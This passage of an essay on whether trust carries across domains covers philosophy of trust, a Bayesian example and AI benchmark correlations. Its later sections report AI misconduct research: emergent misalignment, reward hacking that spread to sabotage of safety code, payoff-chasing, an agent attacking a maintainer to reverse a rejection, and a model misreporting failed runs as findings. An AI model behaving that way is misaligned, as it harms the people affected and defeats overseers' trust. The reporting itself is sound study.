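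Faulkner also argues from what it takes to deserve trust. Someone who is set on a harmful plan asks for a friend's car keys, and the friend refuses. If being trustworthy meant doing whatever one is trusted to do, the friend would have failed, but he did the trustworthy thing. Faulkner thinks this makes sense only if trust is directed at the person, whom we expect to do what is right. Noonan, who retells the story with a father and a teenage son, says the father's commitments include not giving his son the means to put himself in danger. Both explanations work, and on either one a trustor can be wrong about what his trust covers, and the trustee may have to correct him.

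### The comparison with love and friendship

Jacopo Domenicucci and Holton object to the three-place view by comparing trust to love and friendship. In a 2017 passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, they observe that hardly anyone would explain Antony's love for Cleopatra as loving her for some particular thing, or reduce friendship to a relation with a third place. They suggest that trust may be similar.

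Their comparison shows that an attitude to a person can be complete without a task, but not that trust is such an attitude. "Trust her to do what?" is a sensible question that usually has an answer, whereas "love her to do what?" isn't. Another reply, suggested in the encyclopedia, is that if a derivation such as Hawley's succeeds for trust, it doesn't matter whether anyone can produce one for love.

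Hawley (2014), in *Partiality and prejudice in trusting*, thinks that we should trust our friends, but that we can reasonably trust different friends in different domains. O'Neill's example of honest but forgetful friends, whom she wouldn't trust to post a letter, seems to support this view. Domenicucci and Holton could answer that O'Neill trusts these friends completely and merely doesn't rely on them to post letters. I doubt that the example can show which description is right, since O'Neill would post the letter herself in either case.

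### Why a basic attitude can still be a mistake

The dispute doesn't settle when trust is warranted. If Faulkner is right that an infant's trust in its mother is the basic form, the infant of a neglectful mother has that form of trust too, even though it would be better off in someone else's care. An adult who trusts a swindler "as a person" may have the attitude that Domenicucci and Holton describe. Three-place trust can also be misplaced, since an investor could trust the same swindler on many separate matters and be wrong about all of them.

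D'Cruz takes a middle position in *Trust within Limits* (2018), arguing against Faulkner, and against Domenicucci and Holton, that the basic notion of trust is "X trusts Y in domain D". One of his reasons is that this explains why people who trust wisely draw fine distinctions between cases. But someone whose trust is basically two-place ("X trusts Y") can draw such distinctions too, by trusting a friend wholeheartedly and still checking her arithmetic. Wise people draw them because they are wise, and would do so whichever form of trust was basic.

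Jones further distinguishes whether trust fits its object from whether it is justified. Trust fits when the trustee is trustworthy, much as fear fits a real danger. Trust can fit by luck when the trustor had no reason to extend it, but then it isn't justified. Her account also allows trust to be justified without fitting. For example, a parent might leave an unreliable teenager in charge of something important in the hope that being trusted will make the teenager more reliable. Jones leaves open whether such trust is ever justified.

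### Why distrust is harder to confine

Distrust is the hardest case for the three-place view. English speakers say "I trust him to fix the wiring" but not "I distrust him to fix the wiring", and Noonan reports that a web search found no examples of the second form. Domenicucci and Holton conclude that we distrust people without distrusting them to do anything in particular. D'Cruz sees some truth in this but suggests that we might distrust someone in a domain, if distrust can be confined to one.

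D'Cruz starts by distinguishing distrust from the absence of trust. He neither trusts nor distrusts his colleagues about financial planning, because he has no evidence either way. Faulkner had said that when trust in a mechanic's honesty disappears, distrust remains. D'Cruz replies that this describes lost trust, and that where trust was never given, there may be no distrust. Even losing trust can leave someone undecided. Suppose you learn that a person with a perfect record had no choice but to be reliable. You lose your reason for trusting her without gaining a reason to distrust her.

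Suppose a man offers to rewire a house and the homeowner distrusts him with the job. D'Cruz grants that doubts about the man's skill can in principle be limited to wiring and not extend to plumbing. But distrust, as opposed to having no opinion, probably means that the man invited the homeowner's trust and the homeowner refused. One likely reason is that the homeowner suspects he doesn't know the limits of his own competence. The homeowner then can't rely on him to say which jobs he is fit for, so his offer to do the plumbing as well gives little reason to think he can do it. If he seems to make such offers recklessly, the distrust widens. If he makes them because he doesn't care what happens to the homeowner, and not out of mere bravado, it becomes very broad.

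Sitkin and Roth attributed the spread of distrust to violations of values, but D'Cruz shows how doubt about a skill can also make distrust spread. It spreads here because of what the man says about himself. If he had said "I'm no electrician, get someone else", the homeowner would have the same low opinion of his wiring but no reason to doubt him about the plumbing.

A made-up example with numbers makes this easier to see. Mark and Priya both do repairs, and each can do six of the ten jobs that a house might need. Mark says yes to every job, while Priya says yes only to those she can do. A homeowner who asked each of them about all ten would get these results:

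| | Says yes and does it well | Says yes and does it badly | Says no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Priya | 6 | 0 | 4 |

Priya and Mark are equally skilled, but Priya's yes is always right and Mark's is right six times in ten. Suppose a homeowner doesn't know whether the man she hired is like Priya or Mark. If he says yes to the wiring and ruins it, she knows he is like Mark, so his yes to any of the other nine jobs has only a six in nine chance of being right. The ruined wiring is evidence about how reliable his yes is, which affects every job she can't judge herself, but it isn't evidence that he is a bad plumber.

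The same table supports part of D'Cruz's view that trust stays in its domain more easily than distrust does. Mark and Priya are equally likely to do a job well after saying yes, so a good job doesn't help the homeowner decide whether to believe the next yes. A single bad job after a yes is enough to show that the next one shouldn't be believed. But a no is also informative. When Priya says that she doesn't do wiring, the homeowner has good reason to believe her about the plumbing and the roof. Trust can therefore spread by the same route as distrust, though it spreads when someone admits a limit rather than when they do a job well. Real people are less consistent than Mark and Priya, so a single answer from them would be weaker evidence.

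Jones calls someone "richly trustworthy" if that person is trustworthy in some domains and reliably signals which ones. This requires her to judge her own competence well, so that she neither claims skills she lacks nor hides those she has. Human beings have what Jones calls a "patchwork of competences", and nobody can be trustworthy about everything, but a person might be trustworthy about which competences she has. Alfano and Huijts add that when trustworthy people don't send such signals, others have to guess whom to trust or manage alone.

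D'Cruz tests Hawley's definitions with the example of a newly qualified lawyer who begs to represent his uncle in a difficult court case. The uncle is sure of his nephew's commitment but refuses because the nephew is too inexperienced. Taken literally, Hawley's definition makes this distrust, which seems harsh if the nephew is simply young and keen. It seems less harsh if he wants the case to launch his practice, or if he is ignoring a professional duty to know the limits of his expertise. The uncle refuses in all three versions, but only the last two give him much reason to doubt what his nephew tells him about other matters.

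Doubts about good will are broader from the start. D'Cruz says that if you think someone is indifferent to whether you get hurt, you will distrust him in many areas, though you may still count on him to do parts of his job. Such distrust can also be limited to the person's dealings with certain people. In a footnote he credits to Naomi Scheman, D'Cruz imagines distrusting a racist police officer in all the officer's dealings with him, but not in dealings with someone of the officer's own race.

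Distrust also spreads for reasons that don't justify it. D'Cruz cites the philosopher Trudy Govier's observation that once we distrust a person, we tend to read even their good behaviour as misleading. He also takes from Jones the idea of "spillover", in which distrust spreads from its original target to neighbouring ones, as when one refugee's shocking crime turns people against refugees in general. This is quite different from doubting a man's offer to do the plumbing after he was wrong about the wiring, because the other refugees have made no false claims.

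Whether we can trust machines or only rely on them matters less here than it might seem. When people speak of trusting a car to start or ice to hold their weight, they use the three-place form, as *Finding Trust in Government* notes, and naming the function limits the domain. Noonan would call this mere reliance, because he thinks the difference depends on what the trustor believes about the thing. Trusting a bookcase to hold books is reliance unless the trustor believes that the bookcase is an enchanted person who can make commitments. D'Cruz's argument about will has no obvious application to a bookcase, but his argument about limits applies to anything that indicates what it can do. A program that accepts every request is in Mark's position whether or not it has a will.

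Neither D'Cruz nor Jones shows that people who know their limits in one domain know them in others. The homeowner's inference from the wiring to the plumbing depends on this assumption, which may hold for two building trades but fail for less closely related work. A surgeon, for example, may know which operations to refuse but overestimate his ability to pick shares.

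## How much a good record in one domain should count in another

A surgeon's record in the operating theatre is evidence about the quality of his share tips only if surgical skill and investing skill tend to go together in people like him. The more closely they go together, the more the record should count. We can calculate how much with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. This section applies the rule only to skill, because honesty may carry over between domains to a different degree.

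### From spreadsheets to contracts

Suppose Helen runs a letting agency, and a freelancer, Sam, has checked ten spreadsheets for her, nine of them well. She now needs someone to check tenancy contracts, which she has never seen him do. Spreadsheets are domain A and contracts are domain B. Sam's competence in each is the percentage of jobs he would do well in the long run.

Before Sam did any work, Helen could only assume that he was like other freelancers. Suppose their competence averages 60 in both domains, with a spread (standard deviation) of 20, so about two thirds of them fall between 40 and 80. The formula uses μ_A and μ_B for the averages, τ_A and τ_B for the spreads, and ρ for the correlation between the domains. ρ is 1 if competence in one domain exactly predicts competence in the other, 0 if it doesn't help predict it, and negative if people who are better at one tend to be worse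 at the other. The derivation assumes that the two competences are jointly normal, so each follows a bell curve and average competence in B changes linearly with competence in A.

Sam did 90% of the spreadsheets well, but some of that was probably luck. Each job scores 100 if he does it well and 0 if he doesn't, so one result can be far from his true competence. Among these freelancers the typical gap, or noise, is about 45 points a job. Over ten jobs good and bad luck partly cancel, and the variance of the noise in the average score (the square of its spread) falls from 45² to a tenth of that, about 203. The variance of competence among freelancers is 20², or 400. Bayes' rule therefore gives Sam's record a weight of 400/(400 + 203), or 0.66, and the population average the remaining 0.34. Helen's estimate for spreadsheets, m_A, rises from 60 to 60 + 0.66 × (90 − 60), or about 80, and her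 uncertainty falls from 20 points to 11.6.

To get from spreadsheets to contracts, we can split Sam's competence with contracts into a part that his competence with spreadsheets predicts and a remainder that it doesn't. The predicted part changes by ρ(τ_B/τ_A) points for every point of competence in A. The remainder is independent of A, so the ten spreadsheets give Helen no information about it, and her best guess for it stays at zero. Her new estimate for contracts is

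m_B = μ_B + ρ × (τ_B / τ_A) × (m_A − μ_A)

Here the averages and spreads are equal, so the 20-point rise in the estimate for spreadsheets raises the estimate for contracts from 60 to 60 + 20ρ. Her remaining variance for contracts is the sum of two terms. The part of contract ability that spreadsheet ability doesn't predict contributes τ_B²(1 − ρ²), and her uncertainty about spreadsheets contributes ρ²(τ_B/τ_A)² times the variance she still has there. With a correlation of 0.3, these terms are 364 and 12, which gives a standard deviation of 19.4.

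| Correlation between the domains | Estimate for contracts | Uncertainty about it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 66 | 19.4 |
| 0.8 | 76 | 15.2 |
| 1 | 80 | 11.6 |

The first row shows strictly domain-bounded trust, in which nothing carries over. The last row shows full transfer, in which Helen thinks exactly as well of Sam's contract work as of his spreadsheets. With a correlation of 0.3, she should think slightly better of his contract work than she did before, but remain almost as uncertain about it.

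A good record counts only to the extent that it is above the average for its domain. If freelancers did 90 spreadsheets in 100 well on average, μ_A would be 90, and Sam's record would not change the estimate for contracts. Most neighbours can probably keep ferns alive for a fortnight, so a neighbour's success at this is only weak evidence about anything else. The average in the second domain also matters. If freelancers did only 20 contracts in 100 well, the same record and a correlation of 0.8 would raise the estimate from 20 to 36, and Helen should still look for somebody else.

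The formula treats failure the same way as success. If Sam had done only three of the ten spreadsheets well, the estimate for contracts would fall to 54 with a correlation of 0.3 and to 44 with a correlation of 0.8. Distrust spread faster in Mark's example because he said yes to every repair, and the wiring he ruined showed that his offers were unreliable. Helen's calculation leaves out what Sam says about himself.

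### What a direct trial is worth

Suppose Helen gives Sam a few contracts before she decides, and each is as noisy a test as a spreadsheet. If the correlation between competence in the two domains is 0.3, about a third of one contract would reduce her uncertainty about his contract work as much as the ten spreadsheets did. At 0.8, it would take nearly four contracts. Even if Sam checked so many spreadsheets that Helen knew his competence with them exactly, the evidence from them would equal at most half a contract at 0.3 and nine contracts at 0.8.

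Bad results in the second domain therefore soon cancel a good record in the first. With a correlation of 0.3, one botched contract lowers the estimate from 66 to 56, which is lower than it was before Sam did any work. With a correlation of 0.8, three botched contracts in a row lower it from 76 to 57.

Besides the contracts Sam has checked, Helen knows only the population average and his work on spreadsheets. The contracts begin to count for more than both of these together at the sixth contract if the correlation is 0.3, and at the ninth if it is 0.8. If Sam had never opened a spreadsheet, they would also have done so at the sixth.

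If Helen can test Sam cheaply, she doesn't need to know the correlation very precisely. Evidence from another domain is more useful when a trial would be expensive or dangerous, or when the person running it can't judge the result. Parents won't stage an emergency to test a babysitter, for example, and Helen learns from the trial contracts only if she, or a solicitor she pays, can tell whether Sam checked them properly. Evidence from another domain can also help her decide whom to test. If neither of two freelancers has checked a contract for her, she should first try the one whose spreadsheets are better, even if the correlation is only 0.3, because she has no better evidence.

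### How finely to divide domains

Helen could divide Sam's work more finely, for example by separating residential from commercial contracts, or short ones from long ones. Narrower domains match differences in his skill more closely, but they give her fewer jobs in each domain to judge him by.

Suppose Sam has done forty jobs for Helen, five of each of eight kinds. The averages, spreads and noise are the same as before, and every pair of kinds has the same correlation. Helen could form one opinion of Sam from all forty jobs and apply it to every kind. She could judge each kind only by its own five jobs. Or she could combine the record for each kind with the records for the other seven, weighting each by Bayes' rule. The table shows her typical error, in points, when she uses each method to estimate his competence at one kind of job. If she had seen none of his jobs, her error would be 20.

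| Jobs of each kind | Correlation | One opinion for all kinds | Each kind by its own record | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3 | 16.8 | 14.2 | 13.5 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 10.7 | 14.2 | 10.1 |
| 40 | 0.3 | 15.8 | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| 40 | 0.8 | 8.7 | 6.7 | 5.8 |

With five jobs of each kind, separate records are more accurate than a single opinion if the correlation is 0.3, equally accurate if it is about 0.54, and less accurate if it is 0.8. With forty jobs of each kind, separate records are more accurate at both 0.3 and 0.8. If Helen instead spread the original forty jobs over twenty kinds, two of each, separate records would have an error of 16.9, not much better than if she knew nothing about Sam.

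Domain-bounded trust in the strict sense means judging each kind of job by its own record. The last two columns show that this lowers accuracy by four points when the record is short and the correlation high, and by almost nothing when the record is long and the correlation low. A trustor who has watched someone do every kind of job many times can ignore the other domains without losing much accuracy, but few people have that much experience of a new colleague, or of a program that they ask for something different every day.

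The combined method is the most accurate in every row because it judges each domain separately while still using evidence from the others. Nobody does this arithmetic in daily life, but a rough version would be to start with one overall opinion of a trustee and form a separate opinion about a kind of task only after several results on it differ clearly from the rest.

### Correlations between human abilities

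The best-known evidence of how strongly people's abilities in different domains are correlated comes from mental tests. The psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and researchers have since found the same pattern in many populations. Statisticians summarise this pattern with a single factor, a weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much of the variation between people as possible. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that this factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in human scores.

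We can turn that share into a correlation. If every pair of ten tests had the same correlation, ρ, the factor's share would be (1 + 9ρ)/10, so a share of 40 to 60% corresponds to a correlation between 0.33 and 0.56. If spreadsheets and contracts were as closely related as two of those tests, Sam's record would raise the estimate for contracts from 60 to between 67 and 71.

Psychologists disagree about what causes the pattern. Some think a single mental capacity, such as processing speed, is behind it. Others think that tests draw on overlapping sets of smaller abilities, or that abilities help one another develop during childhood. Krakauer separates the statistical pattern from the claim about its cause, and Helen needs only the pattern. She can predict equally well whichever explanation is right, provided that Sam belongs to the same population as the people in the studies.

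Tests of this kind mostly ask people to do short tasks they haven't trained for, so they don't show how much of the skill built over years in one job will carry over to another. In a 1973 experiment, William Chase and Herbert Simon gave chess players five seconds to look at a position from a real game. A master could put far more of the pieces back in place than a beginner, but nearly all of this advantage disappeared when the experimenters arranged the pieces at random. The master's skill depended on patterns that occur in chess rather than on a better memory for any arrangement of pieces.

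An expert's record therefore reflects some general ability, which carries over moderately well, and much special knowledge, which may not carry over at all. Training in one domain makes people differ more in that domain but not in others, which lowers the correlation between domains. For an experienced analyst like Daniel, or a surgeon with an interest in shares, a correlation taken from mental tests is probably too high. Daniel's meeting with a supermarket chain also requires manners and tact, which the tests don't measure.

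### Correlations between AI benchmarks

Evidence about AI models is easier to collect, because developers and outside evaluators test the same model on dozens of benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks). The research group Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on one coding test is therefore nearly as good a guide to its rank in mathematics as to its rank on another coding test, so dividing benchmarks by subject adds little when ranking models.

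*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73 from two earlier studies. Krakauer found an average of 0.82 among eight benchmarks, with individual pairs ranging from 0.42 to 0.96. If the correlation between performance on spreadsheets and on contracts were between 0.56 and 0.82, Sam's record would raise Helen's estimate for contracts to between 71 and 76.

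The correlations for single pairs of benchmarks can be very unreliable. Epoch AI included pairs even if only five models had taken both tests. With five models, the standard 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.73 runs from about −0.4 to 0.98. Averages over many pairs are more reliable, although the same few models appear in many of the pairs.

Analyses of AI models' benchmark scores have found a strong common factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the first factor captured about half of the variation across 39 benchmarks. The two figures are hard to compare because Epoch had to estimate many missing scores and included more kinds of task.

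Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, tested how well some benchmark scores predict others. They gathered 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which covered less than a quarter of the possible combinations. They hid some of the scores and predicted them from the rest. Their method resembles Helen's. It starts from the benchmark's average, adjusts it for how good the model is in general, and adds a correction for the particular combination of model and benchmark.

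Two factors predicted the hidden scores best. The first measures general capability, and all 133 benchmarks contribute to it in the same direction. The second, which Zeng and Papailiopoulos call "domain lean", has long-document and coding tests at one end and competition mathematics and web-search tasks at the other. A model's domain lean doesn't follow its overall strength. For example, two older Claude models from Anthropic score higher on it than OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.5.

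Zeng and Papailiopoulos used a model's scores on five well-chosen benchmarks to predict its other published scores, with a median error of 3.93 points. In a harder test, they predicted the scores of 27 newly released models using only five scores from each model and data from before its release, with a median error of 4.83 points. The published scores come from tests run under different conditions, and most come from the companies that make the models. Even so, this is strong evidence that a few results can support reasonable expectations about many other tests, as long as those results come from several domains.

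A predicted benchmark score is an average over hundreds of questions. A user might learn from it that a model will answer 80% of legal questions correctly, but he can't use it to tell whether the model is right about a particular clause.

### Unevenness within one system

The same models perform very differently from one task to the next. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how AI agents that write and run code are speeding up the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates that, from August to mid-October, agents succeeded without human help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time when writing code for running finished models.

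Task length made less difference than the type of work. In October, agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A researcher who trusted the agents only with the shorter tasks would be relying on an 11-point difference, while the two types of work differed by 54 points. These estimates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over. If they handed over only the most tedious monitoring and the most awkward code, the 54-point gap would overstate the real difference in skill.

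Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. The six included the two models that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, but none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the same project, in which the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65% of the criteria by which Epoch would judge an employee's work. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. But when they asked the same model to design a graphic and gave it many examples of Epoch's style, it produced a graph cluttered with far too much information.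 Both tasks involve drawing charts for the same organisation, so someone who divided domains by subject would have put them together. Hong and colleagues found that the models generally did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones, so it may be more useful to divide domains by how clearly the tasks are defined than by subject.

They also describe an experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra set the output limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Astra ran the experiment competently enough to get results, but misjudged what they meant. Someone who had watched only how it ran the experiment would have seen a good record, but would have been wrong to expect it to interpret the results equally well.

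### Why both findings hold

Scores on two benchmarks can be highly correlated across models even when each model does much better on one than on the other. One reason is that a correlation compares each model's score with the benchmark's average, so it doesn't reflect how hard the benchmark is. Suppose three models succeed at monitoring training runs 59, 69 and 79 times in 100, and at writing code for running finished models 5, 15 and 25 times. The correlation between the two tasks is exactly 1 because the models differ by the same amounts on both, but each model is still 54 points worse at writing the code.

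In Helen's formula, a difference of this sort affects the averages, μ_A and μ_B, but not the correlation, ρ. A user who sees a model succeed at an easy kind of task may correctly conclude that it is better than other models, but would be wrong to expect the same success rate at a kind of task that is hard for all models. Suppose that agents on average succeed at monitoring 70% of the time and at writing the code 20% of the time, that both spreads are 10 percentage points, and that the correlation is 0.8. If a user estimates that one agent succeeds at monitoring 79% of the time, the right estimate for writing the code is 20 + 0.8 × 9, or about 27%.

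Models also have their own strengths and weaknesses, which difficulty doesn't explain. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares subject-specific versions of the Epoch index. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but in software engineering it scored 164 against Fable's 167. Someone who used the overall scores to choose between them for software engineering would have picked the weaker model.

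The correlation between scores on two benchmarks depends on which models we compare. In an invented example, a model's score on any benchmark is the sum of a general level, which is the same across benchmarks, and a specific strength or weakness on that one. Among all the models of the past six years, general levels have a spread of 18 points and specific strengths a spread of 9, so the correlation between two benchmarks is 18²/(18² + 9²), or 0.8. The leading models of one autumn are all good, so their general levels have a spread of only 6 points, while their specific strengths vary as much as before. The correlation among them is 6²/(6² + 9²), or about 0.3, although no model has become more uneven. In both groups, one model's scores on two equally hard benchmarks typically differ by about 13 points.

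Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own figures. Some of its benchmarks include models from both 2019 and late 2025, and models that far apart in time will rank in the same order on almost any test. Krakauer's results fit the same explanation. The average correlation between four benchmarks was 0.90 among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 0.43 among four models released from September 2024 onward. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and Krakauer suggests that newer models have become more specialised, which would also lower the correlation.

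The right correlation for a user therefore depends on what the user already knows. Someone who finds an unnamed program on a website doesn't know whether it runs on a strong or a poor model. If it checks nine spreadsheets in ten correctly, that is good evidence of a strong model, and a correlation near 0.8 is reasonable. But someone who knows that an assistant runs on one of this year's leading models already knows most of what the spreadsheets could show about its general level. Suppose such models average 80 in both domains, with the spreads from the autumn example and the same noise as Sam's jobs. Checking nine spreadsheets in ten correctly would then raise the estimate for explaining leases only from 80 to 81.

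The cause of the correlation also matters more for AI models than it did for Sam. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability makes models better at everything, so developers who improve it for one purpose improve it for all. In a "contingent" world, models need separate training for each ability, and scores rise together because customers want many abilities and developers pay for all of them. The second factor in Epoch's data gives some support to the contingent view, because it picks out Claude models that are strong at acting as agents but less so at advanced mathematics, which matches Anthropic's focus on coding agents.

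If the high correlation between popular benchmarks is contingent on developers' training choices, it wouldn't extend to tasks that few customers ask for and no developer has trained a model to do. A good record with spreadsheets might then be reasonable evidence that a model can handle ordinary tenancy contracts, which many people want help with, but poor evidence that it can handle a farm lease from the 1920s. Epoch proposes testing this by checking whether scores on a benchmark for something unusual still follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for the models.

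## Whether honesty and good will hold across domains

An analyst who reports every forecasting error but inflates his expenses counts against the rule that character, unlike ability, carries over from one domain to another. The formula for using a record in one domain to predict behavior in another works for honesty as well as skill, if we know how strongly honesty in one setting correlates with honesty in the other. Psychologists began measuring that correlation in the 1920s.

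### Eleven thousand schoolchildren

For *Studies in Deceit* (1928), Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave about 11,000 American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when it seemed that nobody would find out. In one test, the researchers secretly recorded pupils' answers, then returned the papers with a key so that pupils could mark their own work. Any answer changed after that showed cheating. In another, children had to put marks inside small circles with their eyes shut, so a very good score meant they had peeped. Other tests used sports contests in which children recorded their own results, and puzzle boxes containing coins that a child could steal.

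The average correlation between one test and another was about 0.23. If a child was one standard deviation more honest than average on the first test, the best guess for the second was less than a quarter of a standard deviation above average. Hartshorne and May also found that the correlations fell as the situations became less alike. Children who copied from the key once tended to do it again on a similar test, but copying was a much weaker predictor of whether they would take a coin.

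In the earlier figures for human abilities, mental tests correlate at between 0.33 and 0.56, so honesty carried over less well than cognitive skill in these data. The comparison is a little unfair because a mental test has many questions, while some of the honesty tests offered a single temptation. Still, the result is the opposite of what the rule about character predicts.

Walter Mischel used these results in *Personality and Assessment* (1968), where he argued that measures of personality traits seldom correlate above about 0.30 with conduct in a particular situation. The philosopher John Doris drew on the same results in *Lack of Character* (2002). He concluded that few people have broad traits such as honesty, although many have narrow ones that are stable over time. For example, a child might be reliably honest about answer keys but not about sports scores. If Doris is right, trust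 in someone's honesty should be limited to particular domains, just as trust in their skill should be.

### Adding up many occasions

The main reply to Mischel was that a single act depends partly on chance, such as whether a child was tired or happened to know the answers, and that chance cancels out over many acts. Seymour Epstein made this case in 1979 using people's daily records of their feelings and behaviour. One day's record predicted another's poorly, but averages over about two weeks often correlated at around 0.8.

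By the same arithmetic, if every pair of the schoolchildren's tests correlates at 0.23, the average of nine tests should correlate with the average of nine others at 9 × 0.23 / (1 + 8 × 0.23), or 0.73. So children's honesty is partly general, and a head teacher choosing someone to look after the dinner money for a year could learn a good deal about a pupil's general honesty from nine different tests.

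However, a trustor often cares about a single occasion, where the gain is smaller. The table shows how well different amounts of evidence would predict a child's conduct on one test of a kind the observer hasn't seen. The second row is based on an assumed correlation of 0.7 between repeats of the same kind of test.

| What the observer has seen | Correlation with conduct on the new test |
|---|---|
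| One test | 0.23 |
| Nine tests of the same kind | 0.27 |
| Nine tests of different kinds | 0.41 |
| Any number of tests of different kinds | at most 0.48 |

Nine nearly identical tests are little more useful than one, because they mainly show how the child behaves on that kind of test. Epstein's averages combined many days, but not necessarily many kinds of temptation. A manager who has watched an analyst report his forecasting errors for three years has a long record in one setting, so her case is closer to the second row than the third. She would learn more about his honesty with customers from a few observations in different settings, such as an expense claim, a reference he wrote and what he did when a supplier undercharged him.

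Doris and Epstein therefore disagree less than they seem to. Doris is right that one honest act is poor evidence about a different kind of act, but people still differ in their average conduct, as Epstein says.

### Adults who cheat in more than one place

More recent studies have compared cheating in the laboratory with behaviour outside it. Dai, Galeotti and Villeval (2018), in *Cheating in the Lab Predicts Fraud in the Field*, recruited passengers on French public transport and found that fare-dodgers tended to cheat more in games played for money. But fare-dodgers who had just been fined cheated less than the others. Cohn and Maréchal (2018) found that school students who cheated in a paid task were more likely to disrupt lessons, skip homework and miss school.

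Both studies support the view that honesty carries over between domains to some extent. These games usually use coins or dice that only the player sees, so an honest person with good luck looks like a cheat. This noise lowers the correlations, so the two kinds of conduct may be more closely connected than the studies measured.

Honesty can also change with the role a person has in mind. In *Business Culture and Dishonesty in the Banking Industry*, Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) asked 128 employees of a large bank to toss a coin ten times and report the results, and paid them for each winning toss. Beforehand, half answered questions about their work at the bank and the rest about their leisure. The first group reported winning 58.2% of the tosses and the second 51.6%, close to the 50% expected from honest reports. Later researchers didn't find the same effect when they tried the experiment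 with bankers elsewhere in the world, so it may depend on a firm's or region's culture. If the effect is real, a banker's honesty in his leisure time is weaker evidence about his honesty at work than a simple correlation would suggest.

### Good will toward some people and some interests

Good will needs separate treatment because it is limited more by relationship than by task. Daniel has good will toward Ruth, but a board member who learned that he had quietly corrected her mistake might conclude that he hides errors from the board. Even Ruth can't count on his good will if her interests conflict with those of someone he cares about more.

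Good will toward a person can also cover only some of that person's interests. A doctor may work hard to protect a patient's health but not mind keeping her waiting for two hours. The doctor's good will is real, but the patient would be wrong to rely on it to get back to work on time. So when the task changes, the trustor should ask whose interests the new task affects and whether they conflict. Nothing relevant may have changed, even if the two tasks have no skills in common.

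AI agents raise this problem sharply because they can serve a user's goal at a stranger's expense. In a post on failures of AI agents, Anthropic (2026) describes how a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used graph-drawing library, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to try to make him reverse the decision. Whoever had set the agent to work might have thought it diligent until then, but its diligence was no evidence of how it would treat someone who blocked its work.

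### Misconduct that spreads from narrow training

Researchers can train an AI model to misbehave in one domain and then test it in others, which would be impossible with children.

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security flaws without mentioning them. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. The researchers then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including answers in favour of AI enslaving humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The researchers called this effect "emergent misalignment", where misalignment means behaviour that departs from what a model's developers or users intend.

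A comparison model was trained on the same flawed code, but in its training examples the user had requested the code to use in teaching a security class. This model showed almost no misconduct elsewhere. Because the code was identical, the damage must have depended on whether the user was deceived. This is similar to the difference between Daniel boring the buyers and lying to them.

Follow-up studies produced a stronger effect and showed that it could be reversed. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, and got misaligned answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time. Wang and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, found that training on a few hundred examples of good conduct restored a model's behaviour.

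MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, gave a model documents describing how to cheat on programming tasks, and the model learned to cheat when it was trained on such tasks. This is called reward hacking: getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. The model then misbehaved in other ways. When asked to work on software for AI safety research, for example, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation but not in all of its work as an agent, so someone who had only chatted with it would have thought it better behaved than it was.

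The researchers could prevent most of this spread by stating in the training instructions that reward hacking was acceptable in that setting. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) quotes their suggestion that the model had learned from human writing to associate cheating with other misconduct, and that the permission broke this association. It objects that a fix that depends on a prompt's wording is not a real fix. But this wording is used during training and changes what the model learns, so it differs from asking a finished model to behave well.

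A habit can depend on something other than a task's subject. In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) trained models in settings that displayed a payoff, such as a balance or score. The models then pursued the displayed number in domains that were not in the training, and sacrificed the real task to do so. Sorting tasks into law, medicine and coding would miss this pattern, because the behavior depends on whether a payoff is displayed.

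### Cheating learned from teammates

A model's conduct can also change without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions told agents not to use special tricks to pass the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

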